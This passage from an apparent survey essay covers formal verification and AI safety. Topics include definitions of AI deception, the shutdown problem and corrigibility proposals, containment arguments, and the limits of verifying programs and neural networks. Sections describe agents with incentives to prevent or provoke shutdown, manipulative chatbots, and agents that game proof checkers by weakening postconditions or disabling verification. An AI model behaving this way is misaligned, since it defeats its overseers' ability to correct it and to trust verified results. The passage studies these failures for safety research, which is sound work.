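The definition thus does not require the deceiver to know the truth. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) does, describing deception as misleading others while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. A sales assistant that tells every customer a product is in stock, without checking, to close the sale is deceptive under the first definition but not the second.

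Sahbane and colleagues ran their check during training and discarded any policy that failed it. In two small games, the agent learned the best honest policy. A comparison method, which removes S's influence on T during training, also prevented deception in the war game. In the other game, S could score only by informing T, so it learned nothing under that method. Their check goes through every possible setting of the game, which they acknowledge might be infeasible for anything much larger.

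### What one must know about a model's beliefs

In the war game, a program can compute what each army would have done in other circumstances because it has their policies and utilities. For a conversation between a person and a language model, one would need to know what the person would have done had they known the truth, what the model would have output had it observed something else, and whether the model would still have misled the person if it could have achieved the same result honestly. To answer the last question, someone must also choose an honest alternative for comparison.

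Experiments can answer some of this, but the results are hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) attributes a belief to a system to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour, and argues that the beliefs of language models are much less stable and more dependent on context than those of people or animals. When researchers change a prompt to see what a model would say if it believed something else, they may change its belief or only start it on a role-play. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that researchers can also intervene on a model's internals to make its answers more or less truthful, but that this does not show that the model gave a false answer *because* the answer would mislead someone.

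One response is to look for intention in the design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. Intention in this sense is easier to investigate, but the definition would miss deception that a model learned without anyone planning it.

Another response is to drop intention from the definition. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as any signals from an AI system that lead people to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. Deception in this sense is easier to observe, although one still has to decide what benefits an AI system. The definition also covers a shop's chatbot that copies prices from an outdated list, if the errors happen to increase sales. Such broad definitions are useful for classifying risks, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*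 argues, but they don't explain why a system acted as it did.

### Five conditions for accepting shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. As a simple case, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and a normal utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes. They look for a new utility function that meets five conditions:

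1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or cause others to.
4. Any new agents that it builds must obey the button too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues study "utility indifference", an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, for an agent that uses U_N if nobody presses the button and a separate shutdown utility if somebody does. The method adds a correction to the shutdown utility so that the agent expects the same number of points either way. Without the correction, an agent that expects 10 points from working and 3 from shutting down has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it has a reason to behave so badly that someone presses it.

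The correction removes any reason for the agent to sacrifice anything to change the probability of shutdown, but it causes two other problems. An agent that builds heavy machinery will not sacrifice anything to make the machinery obey the button, which violates condition 4. The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore expects 10 points with the arm, so it builds the arm and violates condition 3.

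Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the conditions, and an extension addresses the fifth, which concerns new agents. Researchers also disagree about the conditions themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to switch it off.

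None of the five conditions defines "shut down". If an agent is operating cranes on a building site, releasing the controls immediately could endanger people nearby, while dismantling a half-finished structure first could keep the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues assume for their proofs that somebody has already specified safe shutdown, and they call this assumption unrealistic.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

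In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define control by an agent's behaviour instead of its incentives, so that people can test for it without knowing how the agent works inside. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, continuing would be worse for them than stopping.
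- Caution: shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral level.

The caution condition excludes agents that make themselves indispensable. Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent's expected utility for the human is not negative. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as one that always shuts down, which has an expected utility of at least zero under the caution condition.

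An agent could also shut down at the right times without listening to anyone. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It stops whenever the user would be better off without it, but a user who came to want only to be obeyed would be worse off with it than without it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if the human would do at least as well as with shutdown, however their wishes and behaviour changed, as long as the change left them vigilant.

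The definition still permits some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result is good for them. A larger problem is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need to give instructions. Obedience does not refer to the function, but it relies on a definition of what counts as shutdown.

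### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid relying on the human's true utility. The agent has five utilities instead of one. From highest to lowest priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, saying only true things, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi weights them so that no gain on a lower-priority utility can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one.

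In a one-round game where the assistant can act, wait for approval or switch itself off, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone. This is not very surprising, because the highest-priority utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. In longer games with learned utilities, the proven bound on the probability of a violation grows with the errors in learning and planning.

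These definitions still leave out part of what the terms mean. A message counts as truthful if it is true in a formal language about the state of the world and the assistant's observations. "The log shows no collisions" passes this test even if the assistant has switched off the log, although it could count as deception under Ward and colleagues' definition. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can have negative expected utility for the human. The proof that this particular agent is beneficial assumes vigilance and caution, so it still depends on the human's true utility.

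One of the two impossibility results in Nayebi's paper is that no single reward function meets all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down for a reward of zero or replace its reward with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one, and some states that people consider catastrophic have a positive reward. An agent that maximises reward will therefore replace its reward rather than shut down. But Nayebi's agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its five utilities. Its guarantee holds because no move in the game can replace those utilities, and engineers would have to ensure the same in practice.

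The other result is that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. If such a program existed, it could be used to decide whether any computer program P ever stops. One could build an agent that runs P, does nothing in the meantime, and violates the conditions if P stops. P would then stop exactly when the agent violates the conditions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether P stops for every P. A proof about one particular agent may still be possible.

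Nayebi states that, over a limited number of steps, an efficient randomised check can decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. This seems too strong, because an agent might misbehave only if random digits from its environment solve a certain logical puzzle. If only one sequence of digits among trillions solves the puzzle, sampling would almost certainly miss it, and nobody knows an efficient way to show that such puzzles have no solution.

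### Using a definition with gaps

Defenders of these definitions can reply that the gaps matter only in disputed cases. A robot that runs over a healthy worker who would otherwise have walked away has done harm under any default a reasonable person would propose. An engineer who is unsure about the default can require the bound on harm to hold for several. Beckers and colleagues consider the open default an advantage, since people who disagree about euthanasia, for instance, can express their disagreement as different defaults. They add that people cannot properly argue about whether something caused harm until they have made the causal structure explicit.

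Soares and colleagues explain why a formal definition of deception may fail even in cases that look clear. If an agent can gain by misleading its programmers, and they add a penalty for deception to its utility function, the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that the definition does not cover. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the programmers expect the search to fail. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to deceive.

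This objection is strongest when the definition is part of the agent's training. An auditor who applies the definition to an agent trained without it has less reason to expect the agent's behaviour to exploit its gaps. Sahbane and colleagues used their definition in training, and it worked, but their games were small enough to check completely. The check also takes the proposition φ as an input, so somebody has to decide which false beliefs to look for. If a shop checks its sales assistant only for false beliefs about the price, the assistant can still profit from letting customers believe that delivery is free.

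## Whether the formal text says what its authors meant

A sound verifier never accepts a system that violates the specification, but it cannot detect that the specification itself is wrong. The formula for the hand dryer, for example, was true of every possible run, so a verifier would correctly accept a dryer that switches off while the user's hands are still under it. Programs can find many mistakes of this kind, but only the people who set a requirement can confirm that a formula expresses what they meant.

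### Approval and fidelity

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes a requirement from its approved formalisation. The requirement is usually stated in natural language. It may be impossible to compute, and competent experts may disagree about whether a given design meets it. The approved formalisation is a yes-or-no condition on a design. It has a version number and a declared scope (the part of the requirement it should capture), and somebody has adopted it on the record.

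The formalisation may misstate the requirement, for instance through a mistyped threshold or a missing convention about the load at which a limit applies. The checking program may also misapply the formalisation. Engineers can sometimes prove that the program applies the formalisation correctly. They cannot prove that the formalisation matches a requirement written in natural language, because such a proof would need the requirement to be stated formally too. They can trace each clause of the text to a part of the formula, try test cases, and ask a second person to derive the formula independently. Somebody then approves the formula, but Tan stresses that this approval does not prove that the formula matches the requirement.

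In Tan's case study, an AI system wrote a program that generates the geometry of an aircraft's wing spar. The program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt, but engineers still had to judge whether the design was adequate. If reviewers look only at what the formal checks leave out, the checks and the reviewers may both miss the same part of the requirement.

Even a perfect verifier can make results worse if the formalisation is loose. Suppose the verifier admits a share a of the AI system's outputs, and that the old process would have got a share q of those same cases wrong. Let γ be the share of admitted outputs that meet the formalisation but not the requirement. If the cases that the verifier rejects turn out as well as they would have under the old process, Tan shows that the share of correct results changes by

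a(q − γ).

With a = 90%, q = 2% and γ = 3%, the share of correct results falls by 0.9 percentage points, even though the verifier makes no errors. Measuring γ is difficult because someone has to judge the outputs against the requirement itself.

### Admitting the right behaviour and rejecting the wrong

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He still thinks that two halves of faithfulness can be measured. A specification should admit correct behaviour, and it should reject incorrect behaviour. (Lahiri calls the first property soundness and the second completeness. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, use the two words the other way round.)

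The two measurements need only example inputs with their correct outputs, so a tester can make the measurements before anyone has written the program. For the first, the tester checks that the specification accepts every example. For the second, the tester alters the outputs and counts how many the specification then rejects.

Lahiri's example is a program that returns the common elements of two lists a and b. GPT-4 had written a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It requires that the result contains no duplicates and that, for every x,

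x ∈ result → (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b).

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result [2, 3] meets both conditions, but so do [2] and the empty list. A program that always returns an empty list therefore satisfies the specification for all inputs. Replacing → with ↔ fixes this by requiring every element that is in both lists to appear in the result.

The measured score depends on how the tester alters the outputs. The original specification rejects [2, 9] and [2, 2] but accepts [2], so a tester who replaced or duplicated elements but never removed any would give it a perfect score. Lahiri therefore wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. The first half has a similar weakness, since a few correct examples may not include the unusual one that the specification wrongly rejects.

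### What "verified" meant in one set of experiments

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined AI-written programs that a verifier had accepted. A Dafny programmer states what a piece of code must achieve in a postcondition. Without one, the verifier still checks, for example, that the code terminates, but it has no general statement about the result to prove. Vempaty and colleagues therefore report three levels:

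1. The verifier accepts the program.
2. The program contains at least one postcondition.
3. At least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function from a separate specification file.

They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a pipeline that another group published in 2025, in which a language model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. The shares for levels 2 and 3 are fractions of the accepted programs.

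| Benchmark | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, and the model attempted each ten times. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, and about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading too much into the drop from 99.1% to 1.9%. Level 3 only tests whether a name occurs. A good postcondition written inline, such as "the result is twice the input", fails the test, while a named predicate that is always true passes it. The model also had little reason to write postconditions, because the example in the pipeline's prompt had none. It listed expected outputs instead, which the verifier takes as given and the program checks only when it runs. The code itself was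 not bad, as 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the acceptance rate had very little to do with its quality.

In the second experiment, the researchers ran hidden tests on Rust programs from their own pipeline, which enforces level 3 on every component it ships as verified. Every component in the tested programs had met that standard. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). A weak predicate can cause such a failure. For example, if a predicate called *MaxCorrect* requires only that the result not be negative, a program can return 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7] and still have a valid proof. Vempaty and colleagues note that some failures may instead come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

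Good code can also come with a poor specification. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed checks on their specifications. These checks compare the precondition with a reference and run the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

Wang and colleagues found much the same in a larger study of Verus, a verifier for Rust, using 13,716 files generated by several models and workflows. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed three further checks without a warning. The checks looked for trivial conditions, ran test cases and compared the specification with a reference. Of the accepted files that passed the test cases, the verifier could prove 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The true share may be higher, because a failed proof does not establish a difference and the references were not always right. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious-looking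 references and labelled 36 as possibly defective. After one of them was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to it.

### Checking for vacuity

A specification is vacuous if it holds no matter what the system does. This happens if nothing can satisfy its precondition or if everything satisfies its postcondition.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) retells a case from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of models that translate mathematics into the language of the proof checker Lean. The input was a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). One model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the precondition is impossible and the false conclusion follows from it. In an example from *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), a mistranslation makes the conclusion trivial instead.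 The theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum requires one point x whose value is at least as high as the value at every y. If a translator swaps the quantifiers, each y only needs some x with a value at least as high, and choosing x = y always works.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, check requirements of the form "if p, then q" for vacuity. A solver first searches for a state in which p is true and the background facts hold (for example, that a flow rate cannot be negative). If there is none, the requirement never applies. The solver then searches for a state in which the background facts hold and p is true but q is false. If there is none, the background facts already guarantee the requirement.

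None of Hall and Eiers's 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine was vacuous by itself, but two could not be violated if all the others held. One of the two requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in a blood line falls below its lower limit. Another requirement keeps that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. If both hold, the alarm is never needed. But the alarm is there in case the other requirement fails, so deleting it as redundant would be a serious mistake. Hall and Eiers rightly treat such findings as a reason for an engineer to review the requirements, not as proof that one is faulty.

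Vacuity checks would not have caught the common-elements specification. It rejects plenty of outputs, only not the empty list.

### Making mistakes on purpose

Deliberate mutation finds some of these partial gaps. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of a function that removes one element from a list. Removing the third element of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The test suite also contains three wrong answers:

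- [1, 2, 4], which is too short;
- [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an element before the gap;
- [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes an element after it.

Each violates a different line of the correct postcondition, so if a generated specification accepts one, the tester also learns which line is missing.

A tester can also mutate the requirement. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each dialysis requirement, with a changed threshold, a weaker trigger or a wrong action, and had a language model formalise it. In 63 of 64 cases, the solver distinguished the new formula from the original. Every altered set of requirements was still consistent, so checking for contradictions would have found none of the faults, not even one that reversed the machine's response to dialysis fluid that is too cold. The test uses the original formulas as its standard, so it shows that the translation responds to changes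 in the text but not that those formulas were right.

The warehouse engineers could instead mutate the model of the robot by switching off its brakes. If the verifier still accepts "never strike a person", either the formula or the model is missing something.

### Translating back into English

Many people who cannot read a formula can judge an English version of it, which is also the idea behind the fixed sentences in FRET. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) have a language model translate each formula back into English and compare the result with the original clause by clause. One of their requirements is that an element inserted into a list at a valid index must end up at that index. The translation of one candidate formula applied only if the index was "less than the list size". The comparison exposed this as an error,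 because inserting at the end of the list, where the index equals the size, is also valid.

The method is a weak filter when used alone. The model scores each match eight times, and the system averages the scores. Across all the tests with one open model, a correct formula scored higher than an incorrect one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hall and Eiers translate the formulas into English, formalise the English again, and use a solver to compare the new formulas with the old ones. For all 64 dialysis requirements, the two were equivalent. However, this comparison cannot recover anything lost when the requirements were first formalised. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their logic describes only the current state, so it can only approximate a requirement that the blood pump stops and remains stopped. If the formula just requires the pump to be off now, its English version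 will be "the pump is off", and formalising that sentence gives the same formula again. The formulas match even though neither requires the pump to remain stopped.

### Asking about the doubtful cases

Sometimes the original sentence has two reasonable readings, and comparing it with the formal text cannot show which one was meant. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out every number that occurred twice.

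Translating a requirement several times can reveal the ambiguity. Hall and Eiers had a model formalise each of 64 dialysis requirements five times and found that 12 of them produced formulas that were not equivalent. Two of the requirements set limits for detecting air at blood flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, so it is unclear which limit applies at exactly 200. The model then reworded the 12 requirements until all five translations of each agreed. This agreement only shows that the model interprets the new text consistently. The engineers still have to decide whether that interpretation is the one they wanted, so the system shows them the new wording.

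TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri helped to develop, puts the question to the user directly:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for the same request.
2. The system gives priority to tests on which the candidates disagree.
3. The user marks each as right, wrong or undefined.
4. The system discards the candidates that conflict with the answers.

In one test for "Find the shared elements from two lists", the user is asked whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has specified, without reading a formula, that each shared element should appear only once.

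In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less mentally demanding. The study was small and used short benchmark tasks, so the effect may differ in size for larger software. The principle should still apply to the warehouse. To clarify "stop when a person is ahead", an engineer could show the operator a run in which the robot stops briefly and then drives on while the person is still there.

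The system can ask such questions only when the candidates differ, so it cannot ask about a wrong assumption that the model makes every time. Liu and colleagues, who use a similar method, needed a question in only a few of their tasks. A program with access to the right formula answered in place of a user, but real users will sometimes answer wrongly.

### How accurately language models translate

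In May 2025, OpenAI's o3, the best model that Ye and colleagues tested, wrote specifications that were neither too strict nor too loose for 52.3% of programming tasks. Newer models do better, but the figures vary with the task. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026), the work closest to the warehouse, translates requirements for service and factory robots into temporal logic. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses problems from programming contests, and *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) uses theorems from university textbooks.

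| Source | Task | Model | Judged correct in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagliaferro and colleagues | 72 queries about robots | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 96 conditions on Java code, first attempt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 88.5% |
| *Verus-SpecGym* | 527 specifications that compiled | GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 227 theorems | GPT-6 Astra | 83% |
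| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% |

Correct syntax does not reliably indicate correct meaning. In the robot study, 95.8% of the queries compiled, but the share judged correct ranged from 57% in one scenario to 94% in another, and a language model did much of the judging. The model generating the queries started from a list of requirements that people had prepared. When it had to extract the requirements from a free-form description, it missed 28 of 71, including basic conditions about battery charge and human fatigue in one scenario.

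The Java figures may be too favourable, because another language model wrote the English sentences from the correct formulas. Liu and colleagues also tested an open model, which got 85% right at the first attempt on sentences written this way, but 74% on 39 sentences written by a person.

The figures for theorems, however, are probably too low. Zhang and colleagues had an older model, GPT-5.2, grade the translations, and a later review classed only 4 of the 54 rejected ones as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly judging its own work, but Lean also proved that several translations with different grades were equivalent. The newest models may therefore make few mistakes on textbook theorems, but this accuracy may not carry over to requirements, which are often less precise.

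Language models are a convenient way to check specifications, but they also miss errors. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests in *Verus-SpecGym* had shown to be wrong.

Some errors come from what the model has seen. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) finds that when models write specifications for faulty programs, they are misled by the fault more often than they write a specification that is just too weak. It is therefore safer to formalise the requirement before showing the model any code. Models can also fall back on familiar texts. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to specify how the software etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. This specification passed every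 check but had little to do with etcd's implementation.

A translator may repair a requirement without flagging the change. All the specialised models in *FaithformBench* frequently turned wrong statements into provable ones, while general-purpose models did this much less often. Such repairs are unhelpful if formalising a requirement is meant to reveal mistakes in it.

An imperfect translation can still help find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that an engineer at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Engineers can check a suspected bug in the real code, but they can't check a proof that there are no bugs in the same way, so the proof depends much more on the translation's accuracy.

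### Meeting the letter of a check

An agent that gains from passing a check may find a way to pass that defeats the check's purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. Suppose the warehouse software counts a parcel as delivered once the robot scans it in the delivery bay. A robot trained to maximise deliveries might learn to scan the parcel and drive off with it still on board. This would satisfy F deliver₇ as the software defines *deliver*.

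Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has a reason to weaken the statement when the original is hard to prove. Vempaty and colleagues found an example in an early version of their own pipeline. The specification contained a predicate for the correct result, but the code's only postcondition was that the result is not negative, so the verifier accepted code that returned 0. Dafny also has annotations that switch off verification for a piece of code, so an agent allowed to add them can get almost anything accepted.

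Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, LiveFMBench, which shows that gaming the prover inflates a model's measured accuracy. Even an agent that rarely games the prover will probably do so at some point over enough runs.

Gaming also makes test results less reassuring. Suppose a specification rejects 999 of every 1,000 randomly altered outputs. If an agent only makes random mistakes, few will pass. But if it can keep trying wrong outputs, it will find one that passes after about 1,000 attempts on average. Soares and colleagues base their objection to penalising deception on the same kind of search.

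One precaution is to fix the specification before the agent starts work and deny it permission to edit the text. Vempaty and colleagues partly do this by requiring every proof to refer to a predicate in a separate file, which rules out the bare "not negative" postcondition. This does not help if the predicate is too weak. Hidden tests can catch some of those cases, as they did in 11% to 15% of the fully verified Rust programs. But if engineers use the results to train the agent, it can learn to game the hidden tests as well.

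## What automatic proof can and cannot settle

Even if a formula expresses the intended requirement exactly, a computer may be unable to determine whether a system satisfies it. No program can answer some kinds of question correctly in every case, and for other kinds such a program exists but may take far too long. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems wrote them for widely used software on a scale that was previously too expensive.

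### Rice's theorem

Nayebi's proof that no program can predict every agent's violations relies on Turing's result about whether programs stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this reasoning to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

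To see why, suppose that a program D could decide such a property. Let N be a program that runs forever whatever its input, and assume that N lacks the property (if N has it, use the opposite property instead). Some other program, G, has the property. We could then find out whether any program Q ever stops:

1. Write a program Q′ that first runs Q, discards the result, and then does whatever G would do with the input.
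2. If Q stops, Q′ behaves exactly like G, so it has the property.
3. If Q runs forever, Q′ never gets past its first stage. It behaves like N and lacks the property.
4. D's answer about Q′ therefore reveals whether Q stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every Q, so D cannot exist.

The theorem rules out any procedure that always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. We can still prove things about a particular program, or build a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether every line that transfers money comes directly after a line that asks for approval.

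However, a sound verifier must fail to accept some programs that meet the specification. For example, a specification might require that a program never output a forbidden command. If a sound verifier eventually accepted every program that meets this requirement, we could run the verifier and the program side by side until either the verifier accepted or the program output the command. This would decide the question for every program, which no algorithm can do.

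### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies Turing's result to a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human. The researchers grant that people have written a perfectly reliable control strategy in a programming language. To contain the system, a second program must block it whenever it would harm humans and let it run otherwise. This requires a function Harm(R, D) that correctly determines whether running R on D harms anyone, for any program R and input D.

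The proof works like Nayebi's. A program called HaltHarm runs a program T and then harms people, so computing the function Harm for HaltHarm would show whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and conclude that containment is impossible in principle.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment that requires every harmless program to be allowed to run. Suppose a gatekeeper runs a program only if it comes with a proof of harmlessness that a proof checker accepts. If the definition of harm is faithful and the proof's assumptions are true, the gatekeeper never runs a harmful program. It will reject some harmless ones, including versions of HaltHarm in which T never stops but nobody can prove it, but this matters little because nobody needs to run HaltHarm. George Necula developed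 such a scheme, called "proof-carrying code", in the 1990s. The supplier of a program has to find the proof, and the recipient only has to check it, which a simple program can do.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, objecting that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would use a general programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. Their point about language is weak, because engineers have verified many programs written in general languages such as C. It matters more whether programmers designed the program so that a proof exists. Their point about the world is stronger, because whether an action does harm depends on how people and machines react to it, and a proof needs a model of those reactions. An agent that writes new programs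 as it works would also need a proof for each one before running it.

A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, as the paper's own example shows. A "busy beaver" is a tiny program that does as much as possible before stopping, and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, about 40 programs with five states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that a five-state program that stops can run for at most 47,176,870 steps.

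### Finite systems with too many states

Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle a verifier could examine all its states. Suppose a robot's state consists of its position in one of 100 cells, one of ten battery levels, and whether it is carrying a parcel. Those 2,000 states are easy to check. A fleet of ten such robots has 2,000¹⁰ states, or about 10³³, and engineers call this growth "state explosion".

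A model checker for linear temporal logic usually starts by converting the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula. It then combines the automaton with the system and searches the combination for a reachable loop that the automaton accepts. Following such a loop forever gives a counterexample. If there is no such loop, the system satisfies the formula. The time required grows linearly with the number of states in the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. Most requirements are short, so the number of states is usually what makes checking difficult.

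One way to avoid listing every state is to use formulas that represent whole sets of states. Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used this method in 1990 to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states. An engineer can also merge states, for example by treating all battery levels above 20% as one. If the merged model allows every run of the original system, a proof that all the merged model's runs meet a condition also holds for the original. But the merged model may allow runs that the original cannot produce, so a counterexample may be spurious. If it is, the engineer has to refine the model and try again.

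A question can also be undecidable for a system with very few states if the agent can't see which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only observations, and several states may produce the same one. For example, two aisles may look identical to the robot's camera. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can decide, for every such process, whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. The corresponding question about avoiding bad states is undecidable too, and so is approximating the best achievable probability of success. Roughly speaking, the best action can depend on the whole history of observations, and there is no general limit on how much of that history is useful.

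This affects the search for a policy more than the checking of a finished one. If a robot's controller has finite memory, engineers can combine it with the process to get an ordinary Markov chain, which existing tools can analyse. A fixed deadline makes the search decidable, though it often still takes a lot of computation.

The difficulty returns if the verifier must account for the worst that people could do when they see only part of the warehouse. The verifier can avoid this difficulty by assuming that they see everything. People who see more can do at least as much damage, so a bound proved under this assumption still holds, although it may be too pessimistic.

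### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum or zero, whichever is larger. If we know which units output zero, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly determine whether any input in a given region violates a linear condition on the output. However, with n units, there may be up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs to check.

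Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input violates such a condition is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a fast method that found one whenever it existed would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. A simplified version of their proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network:

1. Each input x lies between 0 and 1 and stands for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
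2. Two units compute |2x − 1|, which equals 1 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring this value to be 1 rules out anything between true and false.
3. For a clause such as "a or not b or c", let s = a + (1 − b) + c. One more unit computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), which equals 1 exactly when at least one part of the clause is true.
4. Some input makes all these outputs equal to 1 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

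So a verifier that was fast for all ReLU networks could quickly solve all such puzzles. But not every network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks that advise pilots on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 units and therefore up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their method considered a unit's cases separately only when it had to. Current tools first compute bounds on the network's output over the whole input region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the region, or the two cases of a unit, and compute tighter bounds for each part.

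VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares such tools. In 2025 eight teams entered, and the problems covered a wide range of networks.

| Network | Approximate number of parameters | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice meets a fixed condition over a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 70,000 | Local robustness |
| Classifiers for small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness |
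| Database components | Up to 37 million | An estimate stays within set limits |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network may be easier to verify for a tiny change in the input than a small one for a wide range of inputs. Each of these properties requires the outputs to satisfy some inequalities for every input in a given region. None of them requires an image classifier to recognise every pedestrian.

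The verifiers can be wrong too. One set of problems in the 2025 competition contained networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reported a proof for one of them had a bug. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding can also invalidate a result. A verifier that assumes exact real numbers may certify a network as robust around an image even though the network changes its answer when run with rounded numbers.

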